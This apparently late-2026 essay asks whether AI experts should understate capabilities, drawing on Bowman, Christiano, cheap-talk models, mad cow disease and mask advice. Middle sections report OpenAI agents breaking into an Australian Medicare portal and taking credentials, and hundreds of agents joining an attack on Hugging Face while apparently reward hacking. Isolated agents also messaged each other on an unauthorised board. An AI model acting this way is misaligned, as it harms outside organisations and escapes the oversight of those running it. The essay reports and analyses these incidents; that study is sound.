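A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, shows that researchers can test the claim openly. They gave 153 novices practical laboratory tasks of the kind needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Some had help from AI models of mid-2025 and the rest had only the internet. The core task was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without. When the researchers pooled results from the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but with wide uncertainty.

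The participants were split about evenly, so those percentages amount to roughly four people in one group and five in the other. With numbers that small, a standard approximation gives a range of possible effects, from AI cutting the completion rate by more than three-quarters to nearly tripling it. The trial therefore gives no sign that these models enabled novices to make viruses, but it can't rule out a substantial effect.

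Both results are real, but either could easily mislead an audience if reported alone. The completion rates would suggest that AI is useless for this work, and the 1.4-fold gain would suggest that it had proved its worth. An honest summary needs both figures and their uncertainty, which takes only a sentence or two and doesn't reveal any methods.

The result is also some evidence against the more alarming reading of Amodei's forecast. Two years after he spoke, AI had not given a typical novice everything needed, at least for a task that required hands-on skill. But he was talking about missing knowledge, and a trained biologist who lacks one piece of it is in a different position from a beginner who can't keep cells alive.

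Using the trial to describe AI in October 2026 risks understating what AI can do, since the models it tested are more than a year old. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. Laboratory trials are slow to run and AI companies release new models every few months, so even the best laboratory evidence will usually describe a model that many people have stopped using. A careful speaker would report the trial's date along with its result and say that the effect of newer models is unknown.

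### Why AI is harder to warn about than mirror life

The mirror life warning is the most encouraging of the three cases for anyone who wants to publicise the dangers of AI. It was also the kind of warning Karnofsky favours, since a mirror bacterium could kill its makers along with everyone else. But the scientists who issued the warning had several advantages that AI experts lack.

One was that few people would lose anything by heeding the warning. A presentation to the National Academies (2025) described mirror bacteria as having "limited practical benefit", and chemists could keep working on useful mirror molecules without building a whole organism. AI has no such dividing line, because a company that gives up more capable models gives up much of what its investors are paying for. The horsepox case is closer to AI. Approval of the vaccine could have earned Tonix a government voucher worth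 perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, and the company went ahead despite the objections.

The mirror life group also addressed a small profession that depends on grants and specialised suppliers. If most of its members and funders agree to stop, a laboratory that refuses will find it hard to continue alone. Many companies and several governments are already building advanced AI, and each can cite the others as a reason to continue. Biologists have little reason to make a mirror bacterium, but an AI expert who warns all these developers about a valuable capability cannot assume they have as little reason to pursue it.

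Nobody can try out a mirror bacterium, so the public knows only what experts choose to explain. People who use AI can see its everyday abilities for themselves, so experts who keep quiet about those conceal very little. AI's ability to help make biological weapons is an exception, because companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal doesn't show users what the model could have done, so they depend on the people who have tested it without those restrictions.

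## What do the public and policymakers lose when experts say less?

Researchers who test AI can mislead the public about its limits without keeping anything secret. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that language technology researchers were understating what language models could do. He thought they had overcorrected for exaggeration by companies and journalists, and that some of their claims had become misleading or false as a result.

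### False claims about what models can't do

One of Bowman's examples is a sound result that later papers cited after it was out of date. In 2017 the researchers Jia and Liang used a simple algorithm to add misleading text to a standard reading test, in which a program answers questions about short passages. The added text didn't fool people, but the score of the best program in the study fell from 81 out of 100 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the altered test. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems", and other papers made similar statements.

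This mistake was easy to make because researchers usually study a model's weaknesses long after its makers have announced its strengths. Bowman sampled ten papers on language models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT, a model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance. DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have tested with much the same software, scored 96%.

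His other example is tests that people build to make a model fail. Volunteers or paid workers write questions, and the test keeps the ones that a particular model gets wrong. If a model can answer 95 questions out of 100 and the test consists of the other five, the model scores 0%, so the score is almost no guide to its ability. Bowman adds that someone could build a test like this on which a careful person would also score zero, because people often disagree about the right answers. Some papers still cited low scores on such tests as proof of general failings, such as an inability to handle negation.

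Bowman expected understating AI's capabilities to do harm. Researchers would waste time on problems that newer models had already overcome, and lose credibility with funders and reporters. They would also find it harder to stop harmful uses of AI. For example, if a company uses a biased model to sort job applications, a critic might warn it about the bias but also say that the model doesn't understand language. The company can see that the model sorts applications well enough, so it has less reason to believe the critic about the bias, even though the bias is real. Society would also be badly prepared for much better models if it didn't know how good the existing ones were. Bowman's reasoning is plausible, but he doesn't document a company that ignored a true warning for this reason.

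A commenter on a draft of the paper doubted that researchers were trying to fight hype. The commenter wrote that academics in many fields make existing methods look bad to make their own new methods look better, and that others copy citations without checking them. One paper that Bowman criticised had described a weakness of language models in order to present a model that supposedly fixed it, which seems an unlikely way to lower expectations. Bowman largely agreed with the commenter, and said he had chosen the kinder explanation partly so that the researchers he was criticising would keep reading.

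If the commenter is right, many of these researchers were careless but weren't trying to mislead anyone about AI in general. Their readers still came away underestimating AI's capabilities. Bowman's remedy, which works whatever the motive, is for anyone who reports a failure to say what kind of model failed, whether much better models exist, and whether the test was designed to trick the model.

Models have improved greatly since he wrote. METR, a non-profit that tests AI, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Its estimate was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. Its estimates doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and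 2025. At that rate, a result from three years ago comes from a model that could handle tasks only about one thirty-fifth as long as the best model can now.

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. Benchmarks are an imperfect guide, and an expert who misjudges test scores can still be right about how soon AI will transform the economy. But an expert who lowers her estimates to offset hype is assuming that her listeners' estimates are too high. If she is advising officials who already rely on other experts, their estimates may well be too low, and she would be adding to the error.

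### Christiano's case for telling outsiders

In July 2023, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became METR, was deciding how much to publish about its tests of GPT-4 and Claude. Paul Christiano, who ran the center, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that the team should publish more, even if that increased investment in AI. He wanted to share test results, the tests themselves, and descriptions of what models did well and badly. He was also willing to publish some details of how to build agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps.

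Christiano thought developers would take too few precautions if they underestimated their own models. For example, how much a company should spend to prevent the theft of a model depends on how much harm a thief could do with it. Even a cautious company can fail if it wrongly assumes that its model can't tell a test from real use or can't find a way around human control.

He also expected governments to act on dangerous capabilities they could see. He thought that unless a major accident happened first, information about what models could do would be one of the main things driving policy, and that it would affect policy more than it affected investors or researchers.

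Part of his reason was that outsiders have the most to learn. People who build language models get a feel for their abilities by working with them every day, so they learn little from a published test, while an official or a scientist in another field learns much more. If so, publication has the least effect on the people advancing AI fastest, whereas someone worried about a race would fear that it affects them most.

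Christiano admitted that publication could speed up AI by attracting money or helping researchers improve their models. But many people were already working on AI as fast as they could, and were running short of chips and trained staff, so he expected extra enthusiasm to have less and less effect. He also thought secrecy would delay useful ideas only briefly. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered that the model did better if it wrote out its reasoning.

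His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information were 5 to 10 times the harm from the acceleration. At the lower figure, sharing would still do more good than harm unless he had overestimated the benefits by a factor of five or more. He had no measurements to support either number. He had also helped start the evaluation team, though he said he did so because he already believed in this kind of work.

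He rejected the idea that silence is the safe choice when in doubt. If misjudging AI's abilities can lead to catastrophe, limiting what the public knows could cause one. Silence can also hurt safety researchers. A commenter on his post worried that people who kept quiet about new capabilities were leaving their colleagues uninformed while the rest of the field discussed them openly. The commenter said the first popular AI agents had already surprised many of those colleagues.

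### Is a day now worth half a day later?

Christiano had another reason to worry less about acceleration. Some improvements are easy to find but neglected. If researchers find them now, fewer will be left to find when more money arrives, so later progress will be slower than it would have been. He guessed that if improvements to agents brought AI progress forward by one day, the later slowdown would offset about half a day.

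He also thought a day of preparation would be worth about twice as much later, because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study and governments would be paying more attention. If *r* is the share of a lost day that is recovered later and *v* is how many present days a later day is worth, the net effect in present days is *rv* − 1. The last column below uses a higher value of *v* for illustration.

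| Share of the day that comes back | Net effect if a later day is worth 2 | Net effect if a later day is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 (Christiano's guess) | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano was sympathetic to any share from 0 to 0.9. If a later day is worth two present days, the result ranges from a net loss of one present day to a net gain of 0.8. His central guesses give zero, but he still called the trade probably positive because he thought a later day would often be worth "much more" than two present ones.

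A footnote to Christiano's post says the trade is worse for some kinds of investment, because the share of time that comes back, *r*, can be negative. Faster progress now would then lead to even faster progress later. He thought this was true of getting more and better computing power, but that *r* was probably positive for improvements in software. If *r* were −0.5 and *v* were 2, one day of acceleration would lose the equivalent of two days. His argument therefore depends on what investors do after reading a test result. The world may get some of the time back if they pay for cleverer ways to use existing models, but probably not if they pay for new chip factories.

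The sum is separate from his claim that sharing does 5 to 10 times as much good as harm. If acceleration did no net harm, any benefit from sharing would be enough to justify it. He was unsure whether extra investment did net harm, but he seems to have treated it as somewhat harmful when he made the 5 to 10 times guess.

### How his assumptions have held up

So far there is little sign of the slower progress that was supposed to follow. METR's estimates have doubled faster since 2024 than over the whole period since 2019, and investment has kept growing. Christiano may still be right, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced with less investment in 2023, and the slowdown could still come. But after three years, anyone relying on that slowdown should want some evidence for it.

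His prediction that safety work would grow as AI became dangerous looks better. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was using about 7,000 specialised chips to search its records for misbehaviour by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said the share of its computing power used to make models behave as intended had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". A day of preparation in 2026 probably does produce more safety research than a day in 2023 did. However, OpenAI made this effort after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

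Governments have also acted more, as Christiano expected. But he had made an exception for major accidents, and several then happened, so it is hard to tell how much governments learned from published tests and how much from the accidents.

Christiano was too optimistic about agents themselves. He hoped they would work in steps that people could read and would approve of, and he thought even the models of 2023 would avoid a step that people considered unacceptable. He also thought agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious "reward hacking", or getting a high score in a way their makers didn't intend. METR's findings about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face are hard to reconcile with this. METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack during a test, and that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

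A critic predicted in 2023 that companies would increasingly train agents on whether they succeeded rather than whether each step made sense, which would make the agents' reasoning harder to follow. Christiano offered to bet that visible reasoning would matter more as models improved. Both were partly right. Letting models write out their reasoning has proved very useful, but people still dispute how much models can work out without writing it down.

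The Hugging Face case also shows that readable records help only if somebody reads them in time. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Investigators could reconstruct much of what happened, but only after the attack.

### What other safety researchers thought

In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, was planning to fund research on what language models could do. She expected the research to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought its benefits outweighed this, and she wanted to know whether others in the field agreed. She was guarding against the unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each take a step that affects everyone, and the one who most overrates its benefits may take it even though the others think it harmful.

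Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for years on reducing the risk of catastrophe from AI. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. Eleven of the 30 said their first instinct was to feel torn, so support was less enthusiastic than it appears from these totals. But even if all 17 people who didn't reply were opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour.

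That calculation can't correct for who was on the list or how free they felt to object. A critic argued that someone independent should have run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over the field's funding, had chosen the recipients herself, and opened her email by saying she wanted to launch the project. She also knew who had sent each reply. She was married to Christiano, which she disclosed, and she barred his evaluation team from applying for the money. The survey is good evidence that no large group of senior researchers was trying to stop this work, but weaker evidence of what they would have told an independent surveyor.

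Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, was among those who answered "No idea". He agreed that people probably needed to see what AI could do, but feared that tests would miss the real problems and make everyone feel safer than they were. He also thought nobody had a workable plan for responding if a test revealed a dangerous capability. Christiano's argument assumes that better-informed governments and companies will make better decisions. If they have no good response available, information is less useful and may even lead them to race.

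### What OpenAI didn't tell Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. According to the company's account, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent found a way into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

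Emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), make it possible to work out where the time went. It took 92 days for the news to reach the prime minister's office:

| Period | Length | Why the prime minister's office didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Australia hadn't detected the intrusion, and OpenAI hadn't yet recorded it |
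| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had recorded the intrusion but hadn't told the government |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The agency that runs Medicare had received an email but hadn't passed the news on |

OpenAI may have noticed the intrusion a little before 12 August, so the middle period could be slightly longer. Even so, its silence accounts for only about a third of the delay. For most of the rest, the company did not yet know what its agent had done.

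The silence still mattered, because the agent had found a weakness that let anyone run instructions on the server without a password. The agency's staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. OpenAI had therefore known for about a month of a hole in a government system that a criminal could also have used. On 1 September, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026), Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister and didn't mention the intrusion. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about it. But the government was deciding how closely to work with OpenAI, and it would obviously have wanted to know.

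When OpenAI did report the intrusion, it emailed an inbox for tips from the public, and staff there noticed the message almost 36 hours later. The email said the company had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later account says the agent had retrieved some. The company may have learned this after sending the email. Either way, the first officials to read about the intrusion received a description that understated it.

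Kwon apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, explaining that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it told anyone. Many experts could give the same reason for keeping quiet about what AI might soon do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he now thought "it is better to inform, even with partial information". By then OpenAI had started monitoring its training runs as they happened. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this enabled the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. To report that quickly, a company must find out quickly as well as be willing to talk.

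Australia couldn't count on finding such intrusions by itself. Kwon agreed that the government might never have discovered this one without the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why the government's systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### How one disclosure led to others

OpenAI found the Australian intrusion after another victim, Hugging Face, had disclosed an attack. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed this on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for its response to the Australian incidents, which it found by reviewing earlier tests and training runs. It has since informed more than 100 organisations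 worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

The attack also prompted Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, to search its records. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar intrusions into the country's government websites. This was useful because officials had little way to check for themselves. If Hugging Face had kept quiet to avoid embarrassment, OpenAI might have taken much longer to identify its agents as the attackers, and more organisations might have been left with security holes they didn't know about.

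This is stronger evidence for sharing information than Christiano had in 2023, because people used a disclosure to find and fix problems. But they mostly needed to know which agent had entered which system, when, and how. Australian officials could not have learned which server to repair from a public statement that AI agents are getting good at hacking, though it might have given them a reason to look.

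### Secrecy by companies and understating by experts

OpenAI's delay is an example of a company withholding information. For 29 days, OpenAI knew about an intrusion into Australia's server that officials had no other way to learn about, because their own systems had missed it. A company can withhold such facts to protect its reputation, avoid legal trouble or finish an investigation, even if its staff speak frankly about how powerful AI is becoming.

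An independent expert who plays down AI usually has less control over what people know than one who works at an AI company. If she says that agents are too clumsy to break into a government website, an official can ask someone else or read a published test. She does the most harm if other experts also play down AI, or if the official has nobody else to ask. A company's expert is harder to correct, because outsiders may have no access to the model she is describing.

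The evidence is much stronger for the Medicare case, which has dates, documents and a weakness that staff could have fixed sooner. The argument against experts understating AI rests mainly on Bowman's examples, many of which were probably mistakes, and on Christiano's reasoning. No study has compared the decisions of officials who heard candid estimates with those of officials who heard lowered ones.

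Experts who understate AI's capabilities could still make companies' secrecy more harmful. Officials who think AI agents are weak have little reason to watch for them on government servers, or to ask companies what their agents have been doing. Nobody has shown that this is why Australia missed the intrusion. Kwon called the breach "not super sophisticated", so ordinary poor security may be enough to explain it.

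Australia is now considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. Such a law could set an enforceable deadline for reporting an intrusion, because investigators can later compare the company's records with what it told the government. It would be much harder to enforce a duty on experts to give their honest estimate of what next year's models will do.

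## What happens when listeners suspect that experts are understating?

If an official can't check experts' estimates herself and knows that some experts play AI down to avoid a race or misuse, she has a reason to doubt any expert who tells her not to worry, including those who mean it. How much she should doubt them depends on how common she thinks understating is.

### Why reassurance weakens

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. If the two want the same decision, the sender can tell the whole truth and the receiver can believe it. If their interests are directly opposed, the receiver can learn nothing from the message, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

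An expert who understates AI usually shares some, but not all, of his listener's goals. Suppose the danger of an AI system lies between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, and only the expert knows the figure. An official wants a response that matches the danger. The expert wants a response one point weaker, because he fears that a strong one would start a race.

If the listener took the expert's figures at face value, he would report a danger of 6 as a 5, because 5 is the response he wants from her. She would learn to add a point, so he would report a 4, and eventually his figures would be meaningless. She can still believe a vaguer message. In this example, he can credibly tell her only whether the danger is above or below 7, and she responds at the middle of the range he reports, with 8.5 or 3.5. He has no reason to lie about the range. If the danger is 6, he wants a response of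 5, and 3.5 is closer to that than 8.5.

This loss of detail hurts the expert too, since he wanted 5 and got 3.5. He could use up to five grades of danger if he and the official differed by only 0.2 points, but he could tell her nothing useful if they differed by 2.5 points or more. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides would choose the most informative possible outcome if they had to choose before the expert learned the facts.

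An official often doesn't know what an expert wants. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a new system is dangerous, and she takes burdensome precautions whenever the chance is above 10%. Every expert knows whether the system is dangerous. Honest experts reassure her only when it is safe, while understaters always reassure her.

Out of 100 such systems, 30 are dangerous and 70 are safe. If 40% of experts understate the danger, she will be told that all 70 safe systems and 12 of the dangerous ones are safe. A system that an expert calls safe therefore has a 12 in 82 chance of being dangerous, or about 15%.

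| Share of experts who always reassure | Chance of danger after reassurance | What the official does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Takes no precautions |
| 20% | 8% | Takes no precautions |
| 40% | 15% | Takes precautions |
| 60% | 20% | Takes precautions |
| All | 30% | Takes precautions, having learned nothing |

The official stops accepting reassurance when more than about 26% of experts understate. Below that share, understating works, but it leaves some dangerous systems without precautions (six in every 100 systems when 20% of experts understate). Above it, understating achieves nothing, because she takes precautions whatever the experts tell her. Honest experts can't reassure her either, so she also takes precautions against all 70 safe systems.

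These results depend on how many experts the listener thinks are understating, not on how many actually are. If every expert is honest but she suspects that 40% are understating, their reassurance still leaves her estimate at 15%. An essay that openly recommends understating could therefore reduce honest experts' influence even if nobody followed its advice.

A second opinion helps if it is independent. If two independent experts, each with a 40% chance of being an understater, both reassure her, the chance of danger falls to about 6%, and she can relax. But if both belong to a community that has agreed to understate AI, the chance stays at 15%.

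People may grow suspicious more slowly than these calculations imply. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) surveys laboratory experiments on cheap talk, in which senders have often told more of the truth, and receivers have trusted them more, than the theory predicts. But the players are usually strangers, without the history that a government has with its citizens.

### Mad cow disease

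Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", spread through British cattle from the mid-1980s, when nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips later examined what ministers and officials had believed. The Independent quotes its report: "In their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen." Still, many of them could see objectively that there was a potential risk.

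The British government told the public that beef was safe. *Is it time to rethink UK restrictions on blood donation?* describes how the agriculture minister, John Gummer, publicly encouraged his young daughter to eat a beef burger in 1990. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*, an inquiry found that the government had run a "campaign of reassurances" to prevent a consumer panic and protect beef exports, though it had not deliberately lied. The inquiry called this campaign "sedation".

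The inquiry also found that advisory committees had repeatedly toned down their assessments of the risk to avoid alarming the public. The committees were understating the danger because they passed on a lower estimate than they had reached, whereas a minister who sincerely thought beef was safe was not understating it.

In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably caused a new, fatal human brain disease, variant CJD. In a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (2001), an MP told ministers that farmers and victims' families felt "bitterly betrayed" because nobody who had been in office had apologised or explained the misinformation.

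The distrust seems to have spread to other subjects. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* argues that the handling of BSE damaged trust in regulators just as genetically modified crops were arriving. When British experts advised office workers in 2015 to sit less, some people dismissed the advice, citing earlier health messages they no longer believed. *How did the public respond to the 2015 expert consensus public health guidance* lists BSE among the controversies behind such doubts. Nearly 30 years after the announcement, the article on blood donation still found some resistance to relaxing the safeguards against variant CJD. If those safeguards have become unnecessary, experts are struggling to get a true reassurance accepted because earlier ones failed.

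None of this evidence compares trust before and after the reassurances. Europeans had other reasons to distrust regulators at the time, including a scandal over blood contaminated with HIV. Americans also came to doubt GM food, though their government had not run Britain's campaign. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* reports that the share of Americans who thought GM food was safe had fallen to 27% by 2020, although about 88% of scientists in one survey thought it was. So BSE may explain less of the later distrust than people who retell the story assume.

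Phillips wanted the government's chief scientists to be free to give their advice in public, so that people could tell whether ministers' claims were true. David King, who became chief scientist as the report came out, called this "my mantra". *What the COVID-19 pandemic reveals about science, policy and society* describes how ministers accompanied the chief scientists at daily press conferences during the pandemic. King thought the official advice was unclear and set up a rival group of experts, offering the public an independent second opinion of the kind considered in the calculation above.

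### Masks in early 2020

On 29 February 2020, the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, said that masks were not effective in preventing COVID-19 among the general public and asked people to stop buying them because health workers needed them. *A Failure to Communicate?* records that Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known expert on infectious disease, gave similar advice the following week. In early April, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reversed this advice and recommended cloth face coverings.

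*Mask Wearing as Cultural Behavior* gives two reasons for officials' first advice on masks. Officials feared that the public would compete with hospitals for scarce medical masks, and they were unsure how well masks worked, especially cloth ones. The scientific doubt seems to have been real. *Online National Health Agency Mask Guidance for the Public* compared the advice of badly affected countries at the end of March, and the only ones that recommended masks in public were Austria and countries in Asia and the Middle East. The agencies also disagreed about whether masks carried risks of their own, which a shortage alone wouldn't explain.

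An official who said masks were "not effective" was understating their value if he thought "we don't know," but not if he doubted that masks worked. Adams could have told people both that the evidence was uncertain and that hospitals needed masks first, without overstating either reason.

Some people saw straight away that the advice against masks was due to a shortage. A participant in *Face mask uptake in the absence of mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a Swiss interview study, complained that officials called masks unnecessary "because we simply don’t have enough masks for everybody". An American wrote on the CDC's Facebook page that when the government said masks weren't needed, "red flags went up for me and I started wearing one in public". The reassurance had the opposite of its intended effect on this person, as it does on the official above when she suspects too many experts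 of understating.

*COVID-19 and Masking Disparities* found fury about the reversal in 7% of the posts on that page, and the belief that cloth masks would help to protect other people in 21%. In Norway, *Trustworthiness Over Time on Twitter* found that in one later period, every tweet about the health authorities' integrity was negative, and the earlier advice against masks was one of the two main complaints. Tweets about the authorities' competence were more mixed. *The Social Meanings of Artifacts*, which reports interviews in five European countries, found that some people still doubted masks after their governments began recommending them.

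People who post angrily on Facebook or Twitter aren't typical of the public, and no study here had a comparison group that received frank advice from the start. Even so, these studies show a drawback of mixing motives when giving advice. Scientists should change their advice when the evidence changes, but listeners who think the earlier advice was a cover story may mistake an honest correction for an admission of guilt.

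Distrust doesn't always lead to disobedience. *Trust and transparency in times of crisis* surveyed people in Britain in April 2020 and found that about 36% thought the government mostly told the truth. Yet just over half thought it was doing a good job, and nearly everyone supported enforcing changes in behaviour. Some respondents considered whether a crisis might justify a lack of transparency.

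### Do frank warnings cause panic?

British officials reassured people about beef partly because they feared panic. Sociologists who study disasters have long thought that officials overestimate this danger. Enrico Quarantelli, who began researching the subject in the 1950s, found that people in fires, explosions and earthquakes seldom fled blindly. Lee Clarke reached a similar conclusion in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002). People in such emergencies more often look for information and help those near them.

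Those findings concern people in immediate physical danger, so they only partly apply to somebody reading a forecast. A more realistic fear is that people will act sensibly for themselves in ways that hurt others. Someone who buys 50 masks during an epidemic isn't panicking, but may leave a nurse without any. Officials were also right to worry about beef exports, which the European Union banned a week after the 1996 announcement.

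For the same reason, research on panic can't settle Karnofsky's worry about AI. Like the person buying masks, an investor who hears that AI will be enormously powerful and calmly puts a billion dollars into it isn't panicking.

Americans' response to the AI warnings of September 2026 looks fairly restrained. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. But polls can miss the rare person who turns violent. Earlier that year, someone attacked Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* treats the attack as a sign of public hostility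 but doesn't establish the attacker's motive.

### Do people already discount what AI experts tell them?

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. CBS News (2026) found in May that large majorities thought the companies were promoting AI to gain power and replace workers. In March, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026), three-quarters thought that businesses and the government were doing too little to regulate AI or be transparent about it. None of these questions was about independent AI scientists, so this distrust may not extend to a university researcher who understates AI.

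Suspicion of hype weakens warnings, just as suspicion of understating weakens reassurance. Suppose 40% of experts always reassure the official in the earlier example, 20% always warn her, and the rest are honest. A warning now raises her estimate of the chance of danger from 30% to only 56%, and a reassurance lowers it to only 18%, so honest experts have less influence whether they warn or reassure.

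Some people, particularly those with power, already seem to discount what AI experts say. One US intelligence official dismissed Altman's 2017 claim about China as a sales pitch. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he insisted that his warning was not a marketing ploy. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?* reports that some commentators didn't believe him and that Trump calls the fears about AI a hoax. Accusations of marketing can also be unreliable. Altman made one when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, but OpenAI soon released a security tool of its own and restricted that too.

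The wider public still takes the danger seriously. In the same Quinnipiac poll that found little trust in AI executives, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. People may reasonably believe an executive's warnings more than his reassurances, because warnings invite regulation. Or they may have ignored the executives and taken their fears from the summer's hacking incidents or from films.

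The polls also give little sign that the September warnings changed minds. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% of Americans had followed the news of companies calling for a slowdown. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change small enough to be chance. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in late September. Opinion on extinction, which those questions did not cover, may have moved more.

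An expert who works for an AI company is unlikely to calm this audience by playing AI down. Most of her listeners already distrust her employer's leaders, and they would doubt a true reassurance from her too.

### Can silence go unnoticed?

Someone who favours saying less can reply that these problems come from false reassurance. Gummer was photographed with the burger, and people could compare Adams's advice with the CDC's later guidance. If an expert never mentions her most alarming forecast, people have no such record to use against her.

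Economists have a separate set of models for this, which Navin Kartik describes in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. In these models, an expert can withhold information but can't lie. If listeners know that she has the information and could prove it, they take her silence as bad news, because she would have shared anything good. The defender's reply works best when listeners don't know whether the expert has anything to tell.

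Suppose the official again starts at 30%. An expert who has tested the system and found it safe says so, but one who has found a danger or has run no test stays silent. Silence raises the official's estimate to only about 32% if she thinks there is a 10% chance that the expert has run a test, but to about 81% if she thinks there is a 90% chance.

A university researcher who sometimes comments on AI can therefore keep quiet with much less risk of giving something away than a body like AISI, which is known for testing new models. Such a body could avoid that risk by never announcing results, good or bad, but then it could not reassure anyone about a safe system.

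One person can also keep quiet more easily than a profession can. Flyorov drew his conclusion from the silence of a whole field, and AI experts would find it even harder to hide an agreement to keep quiet, because they have debated in public whether to say less.

An expert can't always choose when to speak. If a senator asks her whether AI could kill everyone and she thinks it could, she can say so, refuse to answer, or mislead him. Refusing would probably alarm him, so even if she had planned only to keep quiet, she would be tempted to falsely reassure him.

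## Can experts state the danger without spreading the means or the race?

An expert who thinks AI could kill everyone can tell a senator that without revealing everything she knows. She can choose which facts to share, in how much detail, and with whom else. AI companies and governments tried several such compromises in 2026. Most hinder misuse or a race, but not both.

### Explaining why winning might not help

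Karnofsky advises anyone who describes AI's power to explain how it could harm its builders, which makes racing to build it less attractive. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, he says he wants listeners to understand how an AI could acquire harmful aims and why good test results might not rule them out. Training might stop only the misbehavior that people can see. He compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who looked unusually clean during a crackdown on doping because he hid his drug use so well.

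This approach withholds nothing, but it takes time. Karnofsky wants listeners to be able to defend their view in a detailed argument, and he expects the most success with people who hear from the speaker often. The approach also does nothing to prevent misuse.

OpenAI's leaders gave both kinds of message in September 2026. Two days before the company released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, Altman wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences" of such capable AI, Axios reported. Greg Brockman called Astra a "generational leap" and said it might qualify as AGI. Altman's warning makes AI sound powerful but gives competitors no reason to slow down. Jakub Pachocki gave them one the following week, when he called for caution because no lab was yet good enough at making AI do what its makers intend, or at monitoring it. Axios also quoted his colleague Dean Ball, who described AI agents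 that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread beyond anyone's control.

Pachocki's message is much closer to what Karnofsky recommends. But it is about what winning the race would be worth, so it couldn't answer Treasury Secretary Bessent's objection that China would not pause.

### Publishing the finding without the method

Tiered disclosure, which the bird flu board tried and failed to arrange, is easier with AI because companies control both the model and the test results. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, list four things that could be hazardous to share after testing a model for dangerous abilities:

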